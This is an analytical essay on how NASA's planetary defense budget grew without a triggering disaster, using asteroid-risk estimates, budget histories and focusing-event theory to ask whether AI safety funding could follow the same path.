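# How planetary defense gained funding without a disaster, and whether AI safety could do the same

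## The asteroid hazard, NASA's program and the panic-neglect cycle

Planetary defense is the work of finding, tracking and, if needed, deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. NASA is responsible for this work in the United States, and its spending on it rose from about $4 million a year in the 2000s to hundreds of millions a year in the 2020s. Funding grew even though no asteroid has caused a major disaster in living memory. Governments more often pay for protection against a danger after it has killed people. AI safety, meaning research, testing and rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, also needs money before the harm occurs, so its supporters have reason to study how planetary defense got funded.

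### What could hit Earth

Asteroids are rocky or metallic bodies, most of which circle the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. Comets are made of ice and dust. NASA (2023) counts either as a near-Earth object (NEO) if its orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The agency calls an object "potentially hazardous" if it comes within 7.5 million kilometers of Earth's orbit and is about 140 meters or more across. Astronomers had found more than 38,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes by April 2025, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General.

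An asteroid's speed, composition, angle and place of impact all affect the damage, but its size matters most. An asteroid around 20 meters wide causes local harm. On February 15, 2013, an object 18 meters wide exploded about 23 kilometers above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blew out windows, damaged buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) puts the energy at about 440 kilotons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

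Estimates of how often this happens differ by about a factor of four. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný et al., 2024) models the whole population of near-Earth objects from telescope detections and estimates that one larger than 10 meters hits Earth about every 40 years. The record of observed fireballs implies one every 10 years, a mismatch the modelers admit is a problem. In the model, the impact frequency of objects under 100 meters falls with roughly the 3.1 power of their diameter, so doubling the diameter makes impacts about 8.6 times rarer. Applying this scaling to both estimates gives one 20-meter impact roughly every 340 years from the model and every 85 years from the fireball record.

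An object 140 meters wide could devastate a region. The Inspector General's auditors cite 2020 LD, an asteroid between 50 and 200 meters wide that passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. Astronomers discovered it only after it had passed. If it had hit Earth, it would have released as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT, dug a crater 3.5 kilometers across and leveled buildings more than 20 kilometers away. An object like this could kill no one if it hit open ocean, or a very large number of people if it hit a crowded region.

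Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 near-Earth objects are larger than 140 meters and that one hits Earth every 20,000 years on average. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues used a more direct method and got a somewhat higher rate. They simulated 5 million objects for 150 years each and counted three collisions with Earth, or 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplied by an estimated 22,800 real objects, that gives 9.1 in 100,000 a year, or one impact in about 11,000 years. This result is sensitive to chance because it is based on only three collisions, and one more or one fewer would have changed it to 12 or 6 in 100,000. On either team's figures, the chance that such an object hits Earth within a 71-year lifetime is below 1%. Nugent and colleagues point out that this is higher than a person's chance of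 being struck by lightning, but it is the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, not a person's chance of being killed by one.

Asteroids about 1 kilometer across or larger can do global damage. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison 1992), a NASA workshop report requested by Congress, places the threshold between 1 and 2 kilometers, where the explosion approaches a million megatons. Dust thrown into the stratosphere would cool the planet, ruin harvests and possibly break down society. Nesvorný and colleagues count about 830 near-Earth objects of this size and expect one to hit every 640,000 years. Nugent and colleagues warn that averaging the risk across all sizes obscures these few large objects because there are many more small ones. The 1992 workshop judged that the large objects posed the greatest risk, and NASA searched for them first.

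### NASA's program since 1992

- 1992: NASA published *The Spaceguard Survey*, with a plan for six dedicated telescopes that would find more than 90% of the threatening asteroids over 1 kilometer within two decades.
- 1998: The agency committed itself to finding 90% of near-Earth objects 1 kilometer or larger within ten years, a target that a NASA study team later called the Spaceguard goal.
- 2005: Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which told NASA to find 90% of objects 140 meters or larger by 2020 (the 140-meter goal), a deadline NASA missed.
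- 2016: NASA set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run its searches, fund missions and coordinate warnings with other agencies and countries.
- 2022: NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.
- Now: NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed to find most of the remaining objects above 140 meters.

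The telescope works in infrared because dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but glow with the heat they absorb. In space it can also look closer to the Sun, where glare hides approaching objects from telescopes on the ground. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date no earlier than September 2027, and the agency has formally committed to launching by June 2028. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready.

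The 140-meter goal grew out of the success of an earlier search. By 2003 the search for kilometer-sized asteroids was going well enough that NASA asked a study team what, if anything, to do about the far more numerous smaller ones. Programs against rare dangers do not usually expand because earlier work is going well.

### The panic-neglect cycle

Funding for a risk usually surges after a disaster and falls as attention fades, a pattern called the panic-neglect cycle. The idea has roots in the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described in American public life in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Downs's cycle has five stages. At first, a problem exists but the public ignores it. People then discover it with alarm and become enthusiastic about solving it, realize what real progress would cost, and gradually lose interest. In the last, prolonged stage, the problem is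 no longer news, whether or not it has been solved. Salon's *On Haiti, America's short attention span strikes again* (2010) applied the idea to that year's earthquake, citing a study of *New York Times* coverage in which the paper's interest in a natural disaster lasted about a week.

Downs relied on his impression of the environmental movement and did not count anything. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measured government activity rather than news coverage. It coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In areas with enough years on both sides of the peak to compare, such as defense, welfare and education, activity averaged 66% more after the peak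 decade than before it. Downs had expected something similar, since he thought that problems that had been through the cycle kept a higher average level of attention than problems not yet discovered.

This makes the test for planetary defense stricter than it first looks. If a scare lifts a budget from $4 million to $40 million and the budget then sinks to $15 million, it has gone through the cycle even though it is still far above its old level. To be an exception, a budget would have to hold its gains, keep growing, or have grown without a scare. Peters and Hogwood also deliberately chose not to use budgets as their measure, because budgets often change through inertia rather than attention. A budget may therefore stay high out of habit, even after attention has faded.

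The funding version of the panic-neglect cycle comes from pandemic policy. In November 2016 the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, a panel of officials, economists and business figures with the World Bank as its secretariat, began work on how countries could pay to prepare for outbreaks. Its report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), describes a habit of throwing money at a serious outbreak and then "neglecting to fund preparedness when the news headlines move on". Several commissions had urged better preparation after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, yet the World Bank still found most countries unprepared (*After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic*, 2017). Peter Sands, who chaired the group, said steady funding is hard to defend because "the mark of success is that nothing happens", a reason that applies well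 beyond disease. Preparedness competes for money every year with projects that have visible results.

The cycle should be even worse for asteroids than for outbreaks, which recur often enough to renew the panic. A 20-meter asteroid hits Earth perhaps once in a lifetime or less often, and the interval between 140-meter impacts is longer than recorded history. If governments paid only after disasters, planetary defense would almost always be in the neglect phase.

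### How a request becomes an appropriation

Whether planetary defense escaped the panic-neglect cycle is partly a question about budget figures, and it is easy to confuse what the president requests with what Congress appropriates. NASA first negotiates its numbers with the White House budget office. The president then sends Congress a request, normally early in the year, for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. The request has no legal force. Committees in the House and the Senate write their own spending bills, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. The resulting law is an appropriation, and NASA can't spend without one. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps spending near the previous year's level.

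A president's budget request is a proposal, and Congress can appropriate a different amount, so a rising request doesn't show that Congress agreed to pay. On May 30, 2025, the White House proposed a 2026 budget that would have canceled a planned visit to Apophis, an asteroid wider than 300 meters that will pass within about 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. The request alone did not cancel the visit. Earlier that month, members of both parties had backed planetary defense at a House hearing covered in *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, though some worried about the White House's plans for NASA's science as a whole.

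Congress also passes authorization acts, which set an agency's goals and may permit spending but do not supply the money. The 2005 Survey Act was part of one, so Congress could order a survey of 140-meter objects without funding it. When Congress does provide money, it may give a program its own budget line, a separately named amount that agency managers find harder to divert than money in a shared account.

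### The argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known favorable assessment of this work in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He judged that "no other existential risk is as well handled" as that from asteroids and comets. Ord put the number of near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometers across at about 920, and the chance of one hitting Earth in an average century at 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of them and saw none on course for Earth, so only the undiscovered 5% posed a risk in the coming century, which lowered the chance to 1 in 120,000. For asteroids above 10 kilometers, the chance fell from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million. Writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, have adopted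 this view, and some regard the asteroid search as perhaps humanity's most successful work on any existential risk.

Ord's figures concern the big asteroids, and for those they are persuasive. The NASA Office of Inspector General had a less cheerful account of the rest: as of 2025 NASA had found only about 45% of the objects above 140 meters, and a single full-time civil servant oversaw the coordination office. More to the point, a risk can be well handled for all sorts of reasons. To get from Ord's verdict to advice for AI safety takes a longer argument, with four premises:

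1. The US government raised its funding for planetary defense and sustained it.
2. No triggering disaster, meaning an event that does serious harm and directly causes a rise in funding, lay behind the increase.
3. The increase came because planetary defense had a scientific constituency, cost little and offered concrete deliverables.
4. AI safety has these features or could acquire them.

If all four conditions hold, AI safety might get lasting public money without a catastrophe to prompt it. A constituency here means the people and organizations that will work to start a program and defend it from threats. Deliverables are results an outsider can check, such as a catalog of asteroids or a spacecraft that hits its target.

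The claims about funding and disasters are largely matters of record, though the record needs some interpretation. Chelyabinsk killed nobody, but it may still have been a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a risk on the political agenda whether or not it does great harm. The causal claim is the weakest of the four. It rests on one program in one country, and a program can have a constituency, a low price and checkable results but be funded for other reasons. A rival explanation is that funding rose when asteroid work served the goals of a host program, meaning a larger, established program such as NASA's planetary science or human spaceflight. If the three features brought in the funding, supporters of AI safety should recruit scientists, keep costs low and promise results that Congress can check. If the host program's goals did, supporters could do all of that and still go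 unfunded until a larger program had its own use for their work.

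## Whether the funding was sustained

The argument's first premise is that the US government raised and sustained its funding for planetary defense. "Sustained" could mean that the money never ran out, that it kept rising, that it survived an administration determined to cut NASA, or that it was enough to maintain the program's staff and equipment. Whether the funding was sustained depends on which meaning is used. NASA has paid for asteroid searches every year since 1998, but by 2025 the equipment it used for them was more than 21 years old on average.

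### The budget since 1998

NASA spent about $4 million a year on near-Earth objects from 1998, when it adopted the Spaceguard goal, until 2009. In the five years after the 2005 Survey Act, the search received about 0.02% of NASA's budget, less than headquarters employees spent on travel. Dreier (2019), chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, traced the later growth in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

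The table below uses Dreier's figures through fiscal 2019. Dreier had only proposals and projections for 2020 to 2022, so the table skips those years. The later figures come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's 2025 audit and NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), except for the 2026 appropriation, which comes from Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). Fiscal years are named for the calendar year in which they end, so fiscal 2014 began in October 2013. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

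| Fiscal year | White House request | Spent or granted | Spacecraft | Surveys and other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 | 43.6 |
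| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 | 43.9 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 | 59 |
| 2023 | – | 135.5 | 90 | 45.5 |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 41 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | – | 300 | – |

The spacecraft is DART up to 2019 and NEO Surveyor from 2023.

The budget rose to $20 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and about $150 million in 2019. The first big increase came a year later than planned. The White House requested $20.8 million for 2011, but NASA spent $7.8 million that year. In 2017 and 2018 NASA received more than the White House had requested, because Congress had begun to pay for DART before NASA formally proposed it. NASA spent $233 million on planetary defense over 2018 and 2019, nearly as much as the $252 million it had spent in the previous ten years.

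Planetary defense spending rose about 42-fold, from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023. (The auditors' figure for 2023 is slightly lower, at $135.5 million.) One published account slightly overstates the growth at 4,175%, because it gives the 2023 budget as a percentage of the 2008 budget. The increase was about 4,076%. US consumer prices rose by about 41% over those years, so the growth was about 30-fold in constant dollars. The growth looks so large mainly because the starting budget was tiny, and in 2019 planetary defense still received only 0.7% of NASA's budget.

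Funding for planetary defense was sustained in the weakest sense, in that NASA never stopped paying for the search. But for twelve years it spent only about $4 million a year, which gave it little chance of meeting the 140-meter goal.

The total planetary defense budget also rose unevenly. It fell from $157 million in 2019 to $135.5 million in 2023, when DART had already flown and spending on NEO Surveyor had not yet peaked. NEO Surveyor received $90 million in 2023 of the $174.2 million NASA had projected it would need, one of several shortfalls that delayed the mission. The total budget more than doubled in 2024.

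Planetary defense funding doubled in a year when the budget of the NASA division that houses the program shrank, so the increase wasn't part of a general rise in planetary science spending. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), NASA's planetary science budget fell 14%, from $3,217 million in 2023 to $2,764 million in 2024. Planetary defense's share of that budget rose from about 4% to about 11%.

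### One spacecraft and a flat survey budget

Nearly all of the budget growth since 2014 went to one spacecraft, NEO Surveyor. The annual budget was $256.2 million higher in 2024 than in 2014, and the spacecraft accounted for $255.7 million of the 2024 total.

The survey program pays for telescope time, orbit calculations, radar observations and deflection studies. Its budget was $40.5 million in 2014 and $41 million in 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that period, so the program lost about a quarter of its purchasing power. Its workload grew as the catalog of known near-Earth objects roughly tripled. Astronomers found more than 26,000 of the 38,000 objects after September 2014.

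Survey funding dropped to $35 million in 2018, as DART's share rose, then jumped to $59 million in 2019, when the enlarged program could pay for more telescope surveys and radar work and took over operating NEOWISE, an older infrared space telescope. By 2024 it had fallen back to $41 million. The program's total budget rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2024, but funding for the part that has to run every year slowly declined.

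Spending on a spacecraft falls sharply once it is in orbit. NASA's budget summary projected that planetary defense funding would fall 77% in one year, from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, and then be $84.1 million in 2029 and $74 million in 2030. The drop comes from NEO Surveyor, whose budget would go from $305.5 million in its last year of heavy construction to $37.1 million once it was operating. Funding for the other work would stay between $41 million and $51 million a year.

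This drop would happen because the telescope was finished and no new mission had taken its place, not because Congress had lost interest. Dreier's 2019 article described the new planetary defense budget as a "flight line" that would support a continuing series of small and medium-sized missions, starting with DART and then an infrared telescope. NASA's projections include no third mission. The Inspector General's auditors warned that the agency may launch no planetary defense missions after NEO Surveyor, though scientists have urged it to try a rapid-response flight past an asteroid, and some want a launch every two years.

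NASA's projections have been too low before. In its budget request for 2020, NASA projected $100 million for planetary defense in 2024, and the program received almost three times that. The projection did not include the infrared telescope, which NASA announced plans to build in September 2019. NASA has no similar project waiting now, so its current projections are less likely to be too low for the same reason.

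Even $74 million in 2030 would be 20 times the 2009 budget, without adjusting for inflation. But Peters and Hogwood found that government activity usually settles above its old level after a peak, so that increase isn't enough to make planetary defense an exception to the panic-neglect cycle. The budget has grown for most of 15 years, which is unusual, but there is little evidence that it will stay high after the telescope launches.

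### Two attempts to halve NASA's science budget

In May 2025, the White House tested the program's political support by proposing to cut NASA's fiscal 2026 budget by 24% and the agency's science budget by 47%, from $7.3 billion to $3.9 billion. Kiraly, who directs government relations for the Planetary Society, called it the largest single-year cut ever proposed for NASA.

The White House requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than the $296.7 million of 2024, while proposing to cut the planetary science budget that includes it by almost a third. NEO Surveyor would have received $266.3 million, about $11 million more than in 2024, and the rest of the planetary defense program would have received $3 million less.

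The same request would have ended the planned visit to Apophis by OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft that is already in space. Then called OSIRIS-REx, it collected material from the asteroid Bennu and delivered it to Earth in 2023. It could reach Apophis in June 2029, after the asteroid's close pass. NASA funds it from its planetary science budget rather than its planetary defense budget, although what it learns about a potentially hazardous asteroid would be useful for both.

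Congress rejected almost all of the cuts. The House passed the spending bill 397 to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later. NASA science received $7.25 billion, 1% less than the year before. NEO Surveyor received $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had asked for, and OSIRIS-APEX received $20 million.

Congress also required NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each of its science divisions. NASA's supporters had wanted this protection because Russ Vought, the White House budget director, had called appropriations a "ceiling, not a floor", and they feared the administration would refuse to spend what Congress granted.

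NEO Surveyor therefore got more money than before in a hostile budget year, but the White House had not tried to cut it that year. It had tried to cut OSIRIS-APEX, which Congress rescued as part of a general defense of NASA science, so the rescue is little evidence of support for asteroid work in particular. Congress also restored money for Juno, which orbits Jupiter, for New Horizons, which is far beyond Pluto, and for a long list of Earth-observing satellites. It gave nothing to Mars Sample Return, a project to bring Martian rocks to Earth. That project had received $310 million in 2024 and had been the top priority in planetary scientists' last two ten-year plans, but it had gone more than two years without a workable plan.

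In April 2026 the White House again tried to cut NASA science, requesting $3.9 billion for fiscal 2027, a 46% reduction. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counted 53 missions that the request would probably end. It again spared NEO Surveyor, along with the Roman Space Telescope and Dragonfly, a drone that NASA plans to send to Saturn's moon Titan. Dreier observed that all three began under earlier administrations, were at the peak of their development and were due to launch within two years. NEO Surveyor's survival is therefore weak evidence that the White House was especially committed to planetary defense. The White House may have been reluctant to discard nearly finished hardware, in which case a planetary defense mission at an earlier stage would have been less safe.

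OSIRIS-APEX had no such protection. The request listed only a handful of the missions it would end. According to The Planetary Society's *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal*, the White House left out the missions it had failed to cancel a year earlier, including OSIRIS-APEX.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill in May. It included at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and another $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. But the bill would cut science funding as a whole by 17%, to $6 billion. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reported that Earth science would lose 38.5% of its budget, but planetary science only 1.6%.

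Under the House committee's figure for 2027, NEO Surveyor would receive $583.7 million over 2026 and 2027, slightly more than the $571.8 million NASA had planned. The committee's figure is below the $300 million that Congress granted for 2026, but that grant was more than NASA had planned for the year. NASA's plan was $266.3 million in 2026 and $305.5 million in 2027. Villafranca said the House amount was enough to keep the launch on schedule.

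On November 12, a Senate subcommittee proposed even more for NASA, including $7.43 billion for science, which was above the 2026 level and almost twice the White House request (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The final amounts were still unsettled later that month, when *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation) noted that stopgap funding would expire on December 11.

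NASA's own reorganization is a less visible risk to this funding. In 2026 the agency merged and rearranged its main divisions and changed its budget structure. The Senate subcommittee kept using the old budget structure because the changes had come too late and with too little detail. The planetary defense page of NASA (2023), updated in July 2026, still listed the Planetary Defense Coordination Office among its topics, but the budget line matters more than the office's name. Planetary defense was a small item in a research account for years before NASA gave it its own program line in fiscal 2018. It would lose the protection of a separate line if the new structure returned it to a shared account.

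### Staff and equipment

NASA's planetary defense staff has not grown with the budget. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General found that a single program executive was in charge of the asteroid program. In May 2025 the coordination office had one full-time civil servant and one contractor. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time employees, below the average of 4.5 since the office opened in 2016. They were responsible for a strategy with 42 action items.

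Most planetary defense work happens outside NASA headquarters, so a small office there is not necessarily a problem. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory manages NEO Surveyor, and observatory teams in Arizona and Hawaii run the main search telescopes. But two internal reviews in 2023 concluded that the coordination office was too weak for its duties. NASA's policy office drafted one but never released it, because it expected resistance from the agency's leaders. The coordination office wrote the other, which asked for a deputy and an executive officer, among other changes. Officials discussed it with their superiors in March 2024, but by January 2025 it had led to no changes. The auditors concluded that NASA had not made planetary defense a priority over the previous decade, even though the program's budget had multiplied in that time.

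NASA as a whole then lost roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026), from the Planetary Society, reported that two weeks before the end of fiscal 2026, NASA had awarded 1,188 new science grants, about 15% below its usual number, and was on track for the fewest in 15 years. The agency had spent the money Congress gave it, but in larger grants to fewer scientists. The newsletter suggested that staff losses and new administrative rules might be responsible, but did not identify a single cause. The grant count shows that the number of scientists NASA supports can fall even when its science budget holds steady, but it covers NASA science generally, so it doesn't show that asteroid surveys received fewer grants.

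The two main search programs rely on aging equipment. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona uses several telescopes, the first of which dates from 1962. Pan-STARRS in Hawaii has two old cameras that need replacing, and manufacturers no longer support some parts used in observatories of this age. Many of Catalina's small staff may retire soon, and its officials told the auditors that their grants aren't set up to pay for training successors on the job.

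The auditors also pointed to a slight decline in discoveries, from nearly 500 near-Earth objects of 140 meters or larger in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. This is weaker evidence of neglect than the old cameras and unavailable parts, because fewer objects were left to find. Survey completeness for objects of this size rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, so the undiscovered share fell from 76% to 55%. If the telescopes had found the same fraction of the remaining objects in both years, discoveries would have dropped from 500 to about 360. On this rough calculation, the surveys did slightly better in 2024 than in 2014, even though the remaining objects are probably harder to see than those already found.

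The decline is clearer in radar. A few minutes of radar observation can greatly narrow the uncertainty in an asteroid's orbit, and the results let astronomers predict encounters with Earth up to 400 years ahead. The National Science Foundation's giant Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020 after what the auditors called a lack of maintenance, inspection and repair. Most asteroid radar work now falls to a 70-meter antenna at Goldstone, California, which NASA uses mainly to communicate with spacecraft. Between its other jobs, NASA's network can observe only about 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year by radar. The agency plans to take the Goldstone antenna out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028, leaving a less capable one as the backup. NEO Surveyor is due to launch in the same period. Together with the new Rubin Observatory in Chile, it should increase detections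 of near-Earth objects about tenfold, and many of those objects will need follow-up observations.

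## Whether there was a triggering disaster

The argument's second premise is that no disaster triggered the increase. Asteroids have done little harm in modern times, but budgets can rise after events that hurt nobody. If planetary defense got its funding because of repeated scares, it would be poor evidence that a field can get funding without them.

Six events could have prompted governments to fund planetary defense. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to Earth. In 1994 a comet hit Jupiter, which showed astronomers what an impact can do to a planet. In 1998 two Hollywood films told fictional stories about the threat of an impact. In 2004 and 2025, astronomers calculated that an asteroid might hit Earth, then later ruled it out. The sixth event, the 2013 explosion of an asteroid over Chelyabinsk, Russia, was the only one that injured anyone.

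### The theory of focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. He thought statistics and program reviews seldom win officials' attention by themselves, and that a problem needs "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or an official's own experience. Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to measure. He thought Kingdon's version was too broad, and was still arguing this two decades later (Birkland 2018).

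*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates coauthor Birkland's narrower 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have much effect. The definition covers near misses, which reveal possible harm, but excludes films, which Kingdon might have counted as symbols.

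Birkland expects attention to jump after such an event and the issue to move up the government's agenda. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated their policy area. A change in policy is much less certain. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but don't often change policy, whereas the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Sudden and severe events have more influence than others, but a single event is often not enough to change policy. The opportunity lasts only while the press and the public are watching. Unlike Downs, Birkland thinks the resulting changes can be permanent.

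If an event raised NASA's asteroid budget, the increase should appear in the first budgets officials wrote after learning of it. DeLeo and colleagues add that many laws passed after a disaster do little more than send extra money to existing institutions, without any review of whether the old policy worked. With asteroids, Congress more often gave NASA new goals without extra money.

### New mandates without new money

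Dreier summed up this pattern in two lines of The Planetary Society's slide presentation *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*: "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The internal events were changes in NASA's own plans, mainly those for sending astronauts to an asteroid. The table shows what followed each of the six external events.

| Event | People hurt | Policy that followed | NASA's asteroid funding |
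|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 Asclepius flyby | None | Congress ordered two workshops (1990) | No dedicated program |
| 1994 impacts on Jupiter | None | House asked for a survey of 1-kilometer objects (1994–95) | No dedicated program until 1998 |
| 1998 films | None | NASA adopted the Spaceguard goal (1998) | About $4 million a year |
| 2004 Apophis alarm | None | Congress set the 140-meter goal (2005) | Still about $4 million a year |
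| 2013 Chelyabinsk explosion | More than 1,600 | UN committee endorsed two international groups (2013); NASA opened its coordination office (2016) | Doubled in 2014, on a request written before the explosion |
| 2025 alert over 2024 YR4 | None | House held a hearing (2025) | Slightly larger request for 2026 |

On March 23, 1989, the asteroid now called Asclepius crossed Earth's orbit at a point the planet had left six hours earlier. It passed almost 400,000 miles away, well beyond the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterward. In *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990), the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics estimated that an impact would have released as much energy as 1,000 to 2,500 megatons of TNT and, in a region like the northeastern United States, killed millions of people instantly. The society called for a systematic search for such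 asteroids and presented its case to the House science committee.

Congress responded by telling NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. The first workshop produced the 1992 plan for a network of six telescopes, which NASA never built. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast, puts the network's cost at about $50 million for the hardware and another $10 million to $15 million a year to run it.

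The comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which struck Jupiter in July 1994, is the strongest candidate for an outside event that brought in money. Landis and colleagues write that the collision gave "significant impetus" to the program NASA started in 1998. Two of the three worked in the office that runs the program, which gives their account some credibility. But the funding took four years to arrive, and the budget was less than half of what the 1992 plan had set aside for running costs alone. NASA couldn't afford new telescopes, so it refurbished old, little-used ones.

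The asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in May and July 1998, the year NASA adopted the Spaceguard goal, so the films and the goal may seem connected. The House space subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids on May 21, between the two releases. One witness, Chapman, assured members in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998) that "we can still sleep well at night". The subcommittee asked for a plan of action and received it on June 9.

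The films followed a real-life asteroid scare. In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, asked astronomers for more data on an asteroid called 1997 XF11. According to EarthSky, the message was meant for a few specialists but reached the press, which played up the prospect that Earth was doomed. A fuller analysis at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that the planet had never been in danger. Nobody can separate the influence of the films from that of the false alarm two months earlier. Work on the searches that began in 1998 also predated both. Lowell Observatory in Arizona had acquired the telescope for one of them in 1990 and started the project in 1993. At most, the films gave a friendly audience to a program that astronomers had been preparing for years.

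Apophis is a cleaner test. In late December 2004, astronomers calculated that this asteroid, about 375 meters wide, had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. According to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, the alarm lasted only a few days because astronomers found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery, and the longer record of its path ruled out a collision that year. For a week it stood at 4 on the Torino scale, which rates a possible impact from 0 to 10 by its probability and the object's size. The same paper reports no higher rating before or since.

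A year later Congress passed the Survey Act with its 140-meter goal. Dreier presents this as an outside event leading to a law, but even that link is doubtful. *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a briefing paper by the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics, traces the act to the 2003 NASA study team, which had recommended searching for objects down to 140 meters. In October 2004, two months before the alarm, AIAA (2004) had also urged the government to extend the search to asteroids smaller than a kilometer and to make one organization responsible for planetary defense. Apophis may have helped the bill through Congress, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

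The effect on funding is easier to judge, because no new money followed. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the White House had not requested, and Congress had not appropriated, new funds for the 140-meter goal. The most serious alarm on record came a year before an ambitious law, but NASA's budget for the search stayed flat for the rest of the decade.

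### Chelyabinsk and the doubled budget

Chelyabinsk is the only one of the six events that could count as a disaster. The asteroid approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can't see well, so nobody had warning. It killed no one, but the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics reports that it injured more than 1,600 people and caused about 1 billion rubles ($33 million) in damage. It was small for a natural disaster, but it fits every part of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event.

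Funding for the asteroid search also doubled from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2014, which is consistent with the theory. But Dreier thinks the explosion probably did not cause the increase, because the White House had already settled on a request of about $40 million when the asteroid arrived in February 2013. The White House wanted the money for a plan to send astronauts to a captured asteroid.

Congress approved the 2014 increase after the Chelyabinsk explosion and could have refused it, but the vote is little evidence either way about whether the explosion mattered. There are only two large increases to compare. Congress held back most of the first, for 2011, for a year, and granted the second at once. But NASA received everything the White House asked for in fiscal 2012, which ended months before the explosion, and again in 2013. Congress had therefore already accepted a budget of $20 million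 without an explosion to persuade it.

The fiscal 2015 budget was the first that the White House prepared entirely after Chelyabinsk, and it requested slightly less for planetary defense than it had the year before. The request rose in 2016, but most of the increase went to DART, and spending on everything else was only about $3 million above its 2014 level. If the explosion had persuaded the White House that the search needed more money, there should be some sign of it in these two requests, and there is hardly any. The explosion may still have protected the increase already in place, because a Congress looking for savings would have found it awkward to cut the asteroid search in 2013.

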